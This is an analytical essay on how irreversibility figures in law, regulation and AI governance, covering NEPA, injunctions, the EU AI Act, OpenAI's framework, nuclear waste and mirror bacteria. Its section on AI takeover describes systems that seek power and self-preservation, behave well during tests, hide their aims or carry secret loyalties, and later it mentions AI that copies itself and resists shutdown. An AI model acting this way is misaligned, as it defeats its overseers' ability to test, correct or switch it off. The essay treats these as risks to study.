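The economist Robin Hanson made the main case against this kind of prediction in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it and it tends to stop working properly. He also argues that immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete with one another. Even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

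Finnveden and colleagues have a fairly good answer on whether values can stay fixed. Cities and companies change because new people keep joining them and nobody can consult the founders. An institution that regularly went back to an exact copy of its founders' intentions would have a protection against such change that cities lack. Hanson doubts that an AGI's values would be separate enough from the rest of its thinking to stay fixed while it learns. Checking against the original is meant to catch that kind of change, although Dai's objection shows how the check could fail.

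Hanson's doubts about the takeover are better founded, because *AGI and Lock-In* assumes a dominant institution without explaining how it came to dominate. Hanson thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that might produce one is a single AI improving so rapidly that it overtakes everyone else, and he is sceptical of it. The argument in MacAskill's later essay does not depend on such a sudden change. If AI speeds up its own development, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of its rivals. The claims to star systems would not require a dominant power. Nobody has seen either process happen, so the likelihood of a takeover remains a matter of judgement.

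The point about aliens matters only if we take "for ever" literally. People living under a dictatorship would not be comforted to learn that it might end in a billion years. A political order that lasts even a thousand years is irreversible over any period a government could plan for.

MacAskill's book favours a long reflection like the one Ord proposed, with limits on competition between countries in the meantime. Hanson's most useful warning is that the authority enforcing those limits could itself become permanent. He expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under free competition, but he accepts that competition may eventually produce convergence by itself, by favouring whichever values help their holders to win. Leaving everything to competition therefore doesn't guarantee that options stay open.

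### AI takeover as one case among several

In an AI takeover, systems with goals of their own would take control from people. The survey *Here Are The Pathways* describes how this might happen. An AI learns that power, self-preservation, and good behavior during tests are useful for almost any goal. Once its developer has deployed it widely, it makes its position hard to reverse. The survey also lists several other routes to a permanent outcome, and one reader added the case of an AI that faithfully serves mistaken values. The routes differ in who could still undo the result.

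| Route | What happens | Who could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own take control | No human |
| Coup | A small group uses AI that is secretly loyal to it | The group |
| War between great powers | One state wins and controls everyone else | The winning state |
| Mistaken values | AI does what its makers wanted, but they were wrong | Its makers, if they kept a way to overrule it |
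| Gradual disempowerment | People slowly lose their influence | People acting together, until the cost becomes too high |

An AI takeover is the most irreversible of these outcomes for humanity. But people ruled by a dictator with a loyal robot army could hardly reverse their situation more easily than people ruled by an AI. A government that guarded only against AI with goals of its own would leave itself open to a coup in which the AI fully obeys the person seizing power.

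MacAskill makes a related argument about the very long term. An AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks this would be worse than a human future is comparing two civilisations. Asking whether the United States or China should dominate the world requires the same kind of comparison, and he sees no strong reason to think people can make the first judgement but not the second. Someone who wants to prevent takeover for the sake of the distant future therefore has a similar reason to care about which people control AI, although this does not make a takeover less bad for the people who live through it.

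The routes also differ in how much warning they would give. Researchers can track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or test how well doctors work without AI, and a government could respond over several years. A system that hides its aims would pass its developer's tests, and so would one with a secret loyalty that activates only in particular situations. In those cases, the point of no return could come when the developer deploys the system, while everyone involved still believes they can switch it off.

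## Where laws and company rules already use irreversibility

Legislators, judges and companies already use irreversibility in their rules. In some cases it obliges someone to act, while in others it only raises a risk's priority or has no effect on what anyone does. The treaties that mention "serious or irreversible damage" mostly rule out one excuse for delay. National laws and company policies are more specific, so the effect of the term is easier to see in them.

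### A duty to report

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before they take major actions that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a dam. Under the current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation of agencies; reports; availability of information; recommendations*, the statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". The US Forest Service distinguishes the two terms. Digging up copper ore is irreversible because nobody can put the ore back. Using a hillside for a ski resort is irretrievable because the timber that could have grown while the resort was open is lost, although trees can grow there again once it closes.

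NEPA obliges agencies to report irreversible commitments of resources but not to avoid them. An agency can state that a dam will permanently flood a canyon and then build the dam. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that the act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. An agency might try to satisfy the reporting requirement with a short list of the fuel, steel and concrete that a project will use.

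The phrase has had more effect on *when* agencies must write the statement. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana. Some leases let the government forbid all work on the surface, so the court held that it could sell them first and study the effects later. For the other leases, the court held that the government should have completed the study before the sale, because it had given up that power.

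Congress narrowed the duty in 2023 by changing "resources" to "Federal resources". Suppose an agency licenses a private mine that will destroy ancient woodland on private land. The old clause seemed to cover the loss of the woodland, but the new one seems not to. The agency must still describe the loss as an environmental effect if it is reasonably foreseeable. The same amendments require agencies to analyse any environmental harm from not going ahead, such as the harm of leaving a wind farm unbuilt. This partly answers the objection that waiting can do permanent damage too, but the clause on irreversible commitments still applies only to going ahead.

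The president signed a further overhaul, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The disclosure duty has probably survived. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which summarizes the bill as introduced, describes new data standards and changes of terminology for the part of NEPA that contains the duty. The sponsors' revised text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), also states what the Supreme Court had already held, describing the result of a review as an "informational document" and adding that NEPA does not mandate any particular outcome.

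In 1978, Congress used almost the same words for a stronger rule when it amended the Endangered Species Act. While an agency consults wildlife officials about whether a project would endanger a species, neither the agency nor the developer may make an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out a less harmful alternative. A developer could pay for drawings during the consultation, but could not pour foundations that left only one possible route for a road. The rule bans such commitments rather than just requiring a report, but only while officials are finding out what the project would do. This temporary ban is close to what the option-value models recommend.

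### Irreparable harm in court

Because a lawsuit over a forest can take two years and a logging company can fell the trees in two weeks, the people suing can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the logging until the court decides the case. In American federal courts, they must generally show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer *irreparable harm* without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest.

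Harm is irreparable when the court could not put it right at the end of the case, for which the usual remedy is money. Irreparable harm is not quite the same as irreversible harm. If a builder wrongly demolishes an ordinary warehouse, the demolition is irreversible, but the harm is reparable because the owner can accept a payment and build another. An unpaid debt can be reversed by repaying it, but the loss may be irreparable if the debtor will be bankrupt before the trial ends.

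In 1986 Richard Posner, the judge whose argument for early emission cuts Sunstein discusses, wrote the test as a formula. The court should grant the injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the probability that the people suing will win, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to them if the court refuses the order, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the other side if the court grants it. Suppose a conservation group has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Felling the forest would do $10 million of harm that nobody could make good, and a delay would cost the logging company $3 million that it could never recover. The court compares 6 with 1.2 and stops the logging. If replanting and damages could make good all but $1 million of the harm, the comparison would be 0.6 with 1.2, and the company could go ahead. The probability of winning and the initial damage are the same in both cases,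 so reversibility alone decides the outcome.

Few judges work out the figures, and not all courts accept the formula, but it shows how a court can take account of permanent losses on both sides, which the strong precautionary principle fails to do. The test also weighs irreversibility against other interests instead of treating it as an absolute limit. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups sued under NEPA to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar that could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even irreparable harm to the animals.

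The Court also held in *Winter* that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. This makes the test a poor fit for new technologies. Someone who could show a 2 per cent chance of a permanent catastrophe would probably fail, as would someone who could show that the damage would be permanent but not how likely it was.

The 2026 overhaul may have taken this remedy away from NEPA cases. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the bill as introduced, explains that the bill would stop courts from issuing preliminary injunctions for NEPA violations. A court that found an environmental statement inadequate could only send it back to the agency while the permit stayed in force. The company might then fell the trees before the agency had corrected its account of what logging would destroy. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will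 let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, an article from the environmental law group Earthjustice, argues that NEPA would be almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies. Bookbinder thinks the change is smaller than it looks, because courts have already become reluctant to cancel a permit when the agency will probably reach the same decision again.

The bill's rules on "project certainty" are even more directly relevant to reversibility. By Bookbinder's account, they would permanently bar regulators from making the terms of a project's federal permits more protective. If a discharge that seemed harmless in 2027 turned out to be toxic in 2035, regulators could not tighten the permit in response. Investors can fairly object to rules that change after they have put money into a plant, but Congress could protect them while keeping more flexibility by letting regulators tighten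 a permit and pay compensation.

### The EU's rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the list, Article 7 requires it to consider, among other things, how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. Under the same clause, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A use has to threaten one of those three to be a candidate for the list, so the criterion hardly helps the Commission single out uses whose mistakes are permanent. For example, a discriminatory job rejection counts as not easily reversible, just as a death does, even if the employer could correct it the next day.

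Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with a different part of the act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, July 2025) lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The chapter also lists six contributing characteristics, one of which is that the risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse". The other five are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, can outpace countermeasures, can set off further risks, and allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage.

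The code's explanation of "difficult or impossible to reverse" resembles the working definition. It includes changes that would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" as well as permanent ones, though it does not specify who would have to make the effort. But irreversibility is only a contributing characteristic, so it cannot make a risk systemic without the essential ones. For example, if doctors across Europe lost skills because they relied on AI, and older models caused this as much as the newest ones did, the risk would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities. It would therefore not be systemic, however hard the skills would be to rebuild.

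Irreversibility also does not determine the most important risks on the list, the four that every developer who signs the code must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the meaning of the list is in doubt, developers must interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the act's definition of systemic risk, not irreversibility.

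Irreversibility has a more definite effect in the rules on reporting accidents. The time allowed for a first report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
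| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Irreversibility cannot explain the order of this table, because a death and the theft of model weights are irreversible too. The first row also requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that covers a country for four days and then ends does not by itself meet the two-day rule. Yet a quick report is most useful while engineers can still shorten the blackout. A developer may also be unable to tell within two days whether a disruption is permanent. The European Commission's code covers cases where a developer reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, but not cases where it only suspects that the disruption is irreversible. A better trigger would be any serious disruption that nobody yet knows how to end.

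### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies can also use irreversibility to decide which risks to watch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on severe harm, applies to outcomes that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI makes a dangerous capability a "Tracked Category" only if the risk meets five criteria:

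1. *Plausible*: someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can follow the capability closely.
3. *Severe*: the harm would reach the scale above.
4. *Net new*: people could not already cause it in the same way with the tools of, say, 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy would exist.

Tracking a category creates obligations for OpenAI. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in that category, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must halt further development until it specifies safeguards that meet a stricter standard.

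The word "or" in the last criterion means that irreversibility is not necessary.

| | People could remedy the harm | Nobody could remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt immediately** | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| **Felt slowly** | Does not | Meets the criterion |

A cyberattack that destroyed $300 billion of output in a week would meet the criterion even if the economy had fully recovered a year later. The criterion excludes only harms that arrive slowly and that people could repair. This is somewhat reasonable, because a company can wait until such harms appear before responding, whereas a response to the others would come too late.

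Irreversibility is also not sufficient, because a risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. An AI that could copy itself, resist shutdown and pay for its own computers would be extremely hard to remove. But OpenAI places this ability, which it calls autonomous replication and adaptation, in a lower "Research Category" because its account of how the harm would happen is not yet mature enough. Researchers continue to study the risk and develop tests for it, and OpenAI may track it later. The company cannot enforce a threshold it has no way to measure, but when a harm is permanent, the first reliable measurement could come too late to prevent it. A precaution that did not depend on measurement, such as limiting which computers a model can reach, would suit these risks better.

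Gradual disempowerment would have even more trouble qualifying. Although it is slow, it could pass the fifth criterion because it may be irremediable. But there is no agreed test for how much a model contributes to it, and people could permanently lose control of their government without the deaths or economic damage that OpenAI counts as severe.

Irreversibility did help to decide one case, OpenAI's classification of self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI used to treat it as part of a wider category called model autonomy. In 2025 it made self-improvement a separate tracked category, describing the risk as plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable". It was concerned that capabilities could accelerate too fast for anyone to follow, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. One sign of the Critical threshold is that AI produces a new generation of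 models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. At that speed, OpenAI expects its existing oversight could fail to identify new risks in time, including risks to human control of the system.

OpenAI still uses these criteria from its Preparedness Framework alongside its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. Under the newer framework, OpenAI judges the risk that remains after safeguards by considering the scale and probability of harm, the two factors that a reversibility test is supposed to supplement. The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, one of the EU code's four named risks, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

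OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source for its criteria, and the early 2025 version of that framework also refers to outcomes that are instantaneous or irremediable. In 2025, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies set their thresholds mainly by how much a model's capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe. All four companies take precautions against the theft of model weights, but these address one irreversible event and are not a general rule for choosing which risks to govern.

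### Nuclear waste that people can take back out

A 2006 French law requires any deep underground store for the most dangerous nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least a century. A 2016 act defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue with the next stage or to reconsider earlier choices and change the plan. The operator must therefore build the store in stages, begin with a pilot phase, and be able to remove waste. Only parliament can authorise the final closure.

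American law has a narrower requirement, called *retrievability*, which covers only the waste, not the whole programme. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 requires a design that lets operators retrieve spent fuel for an appropriate period. For the proposed store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which never opened, regulators required that operators be able to start retrieval at any time up to 50 years after the first waste went in.

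In Germany, operators put about 126,000 containers of radioactive waste into a former salt mine at Asse between 1967 and 1978, without designing the site so that the waste could be removed. Water has been leaking in for decades, and in 2013 the German parliament passed a law to speed up the removal. Engineers have to plan a new shaft and specialised machinery, and the work will cost billions of euros. The waste is still retrievable in principle, but removing it will cost much more than if the operators had planned for it at the start.

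Keeping a store open also has risks, because someone has to ventilate the tunnels, pump out water and guard the waste against theft. If a war or an economic collapse drove the staff away, an open store could be more dangerous than a sealed one, which is meant to be safe without human care. A fixed period of reversibility deals with much of this objection. Engineers keep the waste within reach while they learn how the rock and the containers behave, and later generations can choose to seal the store. People could still dig the waste out after that, but at a much higher cost.

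### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for restraint over mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA contains a "right-handed" sugar. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of both.

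Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The scientists concluded that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with little to stop it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders not fund such work, unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would be safe. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had previously worked towards creating a mirror cell.

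The warning does not depend on an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Because the bacteria would multiply, an outdoor trial would be no safer than full use. Researchers would give up fairly little by holding back, since chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without a living cell. Governments could lift a ban within months if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The case therefore comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for preparing for the worst, including his requirement that the threat be credible.

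A mirror bacterium might starve in nature, because much of the food there has the wrong handedness for it, but it would be unsafe to rely on this. The scientists said that some nutrients have no handedness, that ordinary bacteria can already grow on them, and that engineers could enable a mirror bacterium to use other nutrients too. This does not prove that one would thrive outdoors.

It is harder to say where the restraint should begin. A mirror protein cannot reproduce, so a laboratory that spills some can clean it up, and a ban on all mirror chemistry would block useful drugs for little gain in safety. Mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would need to make its proteins, are a more difficult case. They could not spread by themselves either, but they would bring a living mirror cell closer, and nobody could withdraw the method for making them once it was published.

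## Whether policy gives irreversibility too little weight

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria took irreversibility very seriously, but that danger is unusual. Ordinary decisions about dams, drugs and oil are needed to test whether governments normally give irreversibility too little weight. It would support the claim if analysts left out option value even when its conditions hold: the decision can't be undone, its effects are uncertain, more information is coming, and the decision can wait. It would also support the claim if officials treated two losses of the same yearly size alike when only one could be repaired.

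Leaving a $2 million option value out of the analysis of a $5 billion project will hardly ever change the decision. An analyst who has already counted a permanent loss in full also has little reason to add more for its permanence. A fair test of whether policy gives irreversibility too little weight also has to look for cases where officials give up too much to avoid something permanent.

### What official guidance asks for

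US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells them how in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB explained that if waiting will reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, analysts can put a value on the option to delay. They should count the loss of that option as a cost of acting at once, and weigh it against any harm people suffer during the delay. OMB's example of an irreversible cost was a sunk investment, such as equipment a factory buys to comply with a new rule. This example favours waiting before regulating.

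When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the guidance in *Circular No. A-4* (2023), it used different examples, an exhaustible resource and an endangered species. OMB said that delay may be especially costly when a regulation would prevent irreversible harm, and that preserving a resource now may keep open uses that nobody knows about yet. But it said only that treating such a decision as an option "may be useful." It was firmer about uncertainty in general, asking for a formal quantitative analysis, when feasible and appropriate, for any rule with effects of $1 billion or more a year.

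In an executive order, the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke the 2023 revision of its circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The guidance still includes option value, but its example is once again an investor's loss.

The British Treasury's Green Book, the official guide to appraising public spending, also covers real options analysis, which Dixit and Pindyck developed for business. Related guidance on climate change uses the example of a flood wall that engineers could raise later. Its stronger foundations cost more at the start, but the government pays for the extra height only if the wall turns out to need it.

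Officials in both countries know about option value, then, but they seldom seem to calculate it. According to the OECD chapter on quasi-option value, most cost–benefit studies would simply compare developing a forest now with preserving it for ever, and estimates of the value of waiting are hard to find in environmental economics. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* calls the use of these methods in regulation sporadic. A count of appraisals would be better evidence than either statement, though it would have to exclude the many rules that agencies can easily revise, since those have little option value to calculate.

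### Waiting to drill for oil

Offshore drilling meets the conditions for option value unusually well. Nobody can put the oil back or fully undo a large spill, future prices and environmental costs are uncertain, and oil left in the ground will still be there in ten years. The law professor Michael Livermore (2013) argued that officials nevertheless treat drilling as a now-or-never choice. Because they leave out the value of waiting, they allow companies to extract the oil too early.

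Livermore took this argument to court for the Center for Sustainable Economy, an Oregon non-profit. The US Department of the Interior schedules sales of offshore drilling rights five years at a time. Its programme for 2012 to 2017 had 15 potential sales, 12 in the Gulf of Mexico and 3 off Alaska. The law requires the department to choose the timing that best meets national energy needs, and earlier rulings required it to quantify costs when it could. The Center argued that waiting had a value, that economists knew how to measure it, and that the department had acted irrationally by giving no figure for it.

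In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted much of the economic case for waiting. While officials wait, drilling may become cheaper and safer, scientists may learn more about the damage from fossil fuels, and renewable energy may reduce the need for oil. The judges said delay therefore had a "tangible present economic benefit". Livermore later wrote in *Offshore drilling*, published in The Conversation, that the court had rejected the now-or-never fallacy, even though it let the drilling programme stand.

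The Center lost because the court held that the department could discuss the value of waiting in words. There was no established method for pricing it in offshore leasing, and the Center acknowledged that the department had never tried. Officials would have had to forecast progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and then estimate the value of unknown benefits and harms. The judges quoted Livermore's own article on how much data this would take. They described their holding as narrow, and said that if the path had been "well worn", it might have been irrational for the department not to follow it.

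That reasoning gives agencies little incentive to start calculating option value. They don't have to do it until the method is established, which is unlikely to happen unless agencies use it. The court has not become noticeably more demanding about leasing programmes in general. When it upheld a later one in *Healthy Gulf*, it said that the law does not require "analytical perfection".

The department did put figures on the harm from *not* drilling. It assumed that Americans would replace most of the missing fuel with oil and gas from onshore wells and foreign tankers, and it estimated the resulting air pollution and spills. In every area it considered, the environmental and social costs of these substitutes were at least as high as those of drilling. It was reasonable to count these costs, but the department only discussed what the country would gain by waiting and did not put a figure on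 it.

That discussion still had some effect. The department scheduled the sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort seas, north of Alaska, late in the programme, partly so that it could gather more information. In October 2015, after oil prices had fallen and Shell had stopped exploring there, the department cancelled both sales. If it had sold the rights in 2012, it could have stopped the drilling only by taking back rights companies had already bought. The case is good evidence that officials leave option value out of their figures, but weaker evidence that they ignore it when they decide.

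### Where the counting stops

An analyst can underweight permanence just by choosing a time horizon. The table gives the present value of losing 1 unit a year for different lengths of time.

| Discount rate | Loss lasts 10 years | Loss lasts 30 years | Loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.0 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| 3% | 8.5 | 19.6 | 33.3 |
| 7% | 7.0 | 12.4 | 14.3 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a permanent loss of 1 a year has a present value of about 33. An analyst who stops counting after thirty years records only about 20, the same figure as for a loss that ends after thirty years. The analyst therefore misses 41 per cent of the permanent loss, or 55 per cent at a discount rate of 2 per cent.

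Discounting shrinks a cost in 2090 by the same proportion whether or not anyone could have repaired the damage by then, so it isn't a bias against permanent losses in particular. But the discount rate determines how much worse a permanent loss counts than a temporary one. A permanent loss counts as more than five times as bad as one that lasts ten years at a rate of 2 per cent, but only twice as bad at 7 per cent. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3 and 7 per cent, while in 2023 the Office of Management and Budget set a default of 2 per cent for the first thirty years, with separate guidance for later effects. Returning to the 2003 circular therefore reduced the weight of permanent harm in American appraisals, even those that don't mention irreversibility.

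British analysts start from a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, and the Green Book's 2022 edition suggests a working horizon of ten years for many proposals and up to sixty for buildings and infrastructure. At that rate, the first ten years account for less than 30 per cent of the discounted value of a permanent loss. The Treasury allows longer periods, so an official who used ten years for a scheme that permanently drained a wetland would be applying the guidance badly. The guidance alone does not show how often this happens.

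### Elections and early costs

Governments usually face voters every few years, but the benefit of preventing a permanent loss may take decades to appear. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to spend on relief rather than preparation.

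Much of the damage in that study was repairable, so the study is evidence that voters undervalue prevention generally. But even if politicians neglected all prevention equally, a preference for relief would do the most harm where relief cannot work. A government that neglected its flood defences can rebuild the houses afterwards, but it cannot bring back a rare species that it allowed to die out.

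### Losses that are hard to price

Officials also tend to leave out what they cannot quantify. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental statements because it could not quantify the risk. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) makes a similar criticism about climate tipping points and describes OMB's guidance since 2003 as vague.

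The strong feedbacks that make tipping points dangerous also make their risks hard to quantify. In a system with such feedbacks, very large losses are more common than a bell curve would imply, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*. These losses are still rare, so researchers have too few cases to estimate how fat the tail is. Farber reports a result by the economist Martin Weitzman that people who can't estimate the probabilities precisely should act as though the tail were fat, even if extreme losses are actually very unlikely.

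Farber proposes a way to decide without probabilities. Officials choose a weight, α, for the worst plausible case and give the remainder, 1 − α, to the best. Suppose a project could gain $4 billion or lose $10 billion. It scores +$1.2 billion and goes ahead if α is 0.2, but scores −$1.6 billion and is rejected if α is 0.4. The method requires officials to state how pessimistic they are, and OMB could publish standard values for α. It gives no separate weight to irreversibility, but an analyst who uses it can't omit a permanent catastrophe just because its probability is unknown.

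Difficulty of measurement is the proposed cause with the most direct evidence, since both the nuclear commission and the Interior Department gave it as their reason. It affects reversible harms too, but it probably affects permanent ones more, because option value and irreplaceable things are especially hard to price.

### Vague definitions and competition

Buhr and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the relevant scientific papers left "irreversible" undefined. Without a clear definition, officials can easily ignore a warning of irreversible change, but campaigners can just as easily call any unwelcome change irreversible, and officials cannot rebut them. Vagueness therefore explains inconsistent decisions better than it explains decisions that consistently give irreversibility too little weight.

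Competition more clearly leads to irreversibility being given too little weight. In the earlier mine example, opening at once was worth 5 and waiting for the geologists was worth 7. Suppose that two companies want the mine, and that whoever opens it pays for any harm. If the rival has a probability *r* of opening it during the wait, waiting is worth only 7 × (1 − *r*) to each company. Once *r* is above about 29 per cent, both do better by trying to open the mine immediately, even though the region would gain more if both waited. Companies that don't pay for the harm have even less reason to wait.

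AI companies have planned for this competitive pressure. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause is evidence that the pressure exists, but not that it has changed what the company does, because OpenAI may never use it. The pressure matters most for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

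### When people fear permanent change too much

People often prefer what they already have. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo, 1991) surveyed electricity customers in California, some with a reliable supply and others with frequent power cuts. About 60 per cent of those with a reliable supply ranked it first, and only 6 per cent preferred frequent cuts with a 30 per cent discount. Of those with frequent cuts, 58 per cent ranked their own service first, and only 6 per cent preferred to pay 30 per cent more for a reliable supply.

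Officials with the same status quo bias might give irreversibility too much weight. They would notice that a new dam is permanent and overlook permanent losses from not building it, such as deaths caused by smoke from the coal plants it would have replaced.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. Anyone who answers yes should be able to explain why the present level is the best one. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. People who object to making everyone cleverer rarely want to make everyone less clever, so they need a reason to think that humanity is already at the ideal point.

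Irreversibility can be a reason to reject change in either direction. Suppose hydrologists are still studying a lake, and a planner refuses both a permanent dam that would raise the water and a permanent channel that would lower it. Either could be a mistake that nobody can correct, so the planner may not be biased. One can check by asking about temporary versions. A planner who also rejects a dam that engineers could remove next year at little cost is objecting to something other than permanence.

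Caution has sometimes done more harm than the danger it was meant to avoid. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices led people to use less energy in cold weather, and that this caused more deaths than the accident. The estimate leaves out any accidents that the shutdown prevented, but it counts against the assumption that shutting down was the safe choice.

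Drug approval may be too strict for the deadliest diseases. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer is about 25 per cent, because patients lose much more by missing an effective drug than by trying a useless one.

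Deaths were possible on both sides of these decisions, so the officials gave irreversibility more weight on one side than on the other, rather than too much weight overall. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* points out that regulations can themselves be hard to revoke, and that analysts rarely discuss this.

The public seems to value flexibility in both directions. In a Sardinian survey that the OECD chapter describes, residents would pay more for cautious plans for a nearby wetland if researchers told them that scientists could still learn about it. People surveyed about Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, wanted a large discount for committing to a clean-up immediately. An appraisal that counted option value only for nature, or only for investors, would not reflect what either group wanted.

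### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Recent proposals to ban superintelligence mix irreversibility with severity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders argued from severity and urgency, calling AI a "national emergency," according to Newsweek.

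The bill's ban on precursors fits an argument from irreversibility better than one from severity. If a government could withdraw a harmful system, it could wait for one to appear before acting, so banning precursors makes most sense if withdrawal might be impossible. Someone could still defend the ban on severity alone, by arguing that the first disaster would be too large to accept even if people recovered from it.

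A November 2026 article in the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, the bill would treat a model its developer can quickly switch off like a system nobody could stop. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban is closer to a reversibility test, because such a process might move too fast for anyone to correct.

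The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025, relies mainly on the severity of the dangers it lists, which range from economic obsolescence to human extinction. But the prohibition it calls for is itself reversible, because it would last only until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and strong public support for building it. Campaigners lose little by failing to separate severity from irreversibility when the danger is extinction, since both lead to the same conclusion. The distinction matters more for economic harms, because a government can respond later to a rise in unemployment but may be unable to reverse a loss of workers' political influence.

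### Too little weight for some losses

The evidence does not support the claim that policy gives irreversibility too little weight everywhere. The cases of Japan's reactors and American cancer drugs suggest that policy can give it too much weight, at least when the danger is vivid and people would blame officials for it.

Good evidence supports the narrower claim that official appraisals give too little weight to permanent losses that build up slowly, have no obvious price and result from going ahead with a project. An analyst who counts only the first thirty years of effects certainly undervalues such losses, and officials in the offshore oil case left the value of waiting out of their figures. It is less clear how many decisions would change if analysts corrected these errors, since ordinary pricing questions mattered more in the Costa Rican forest study.

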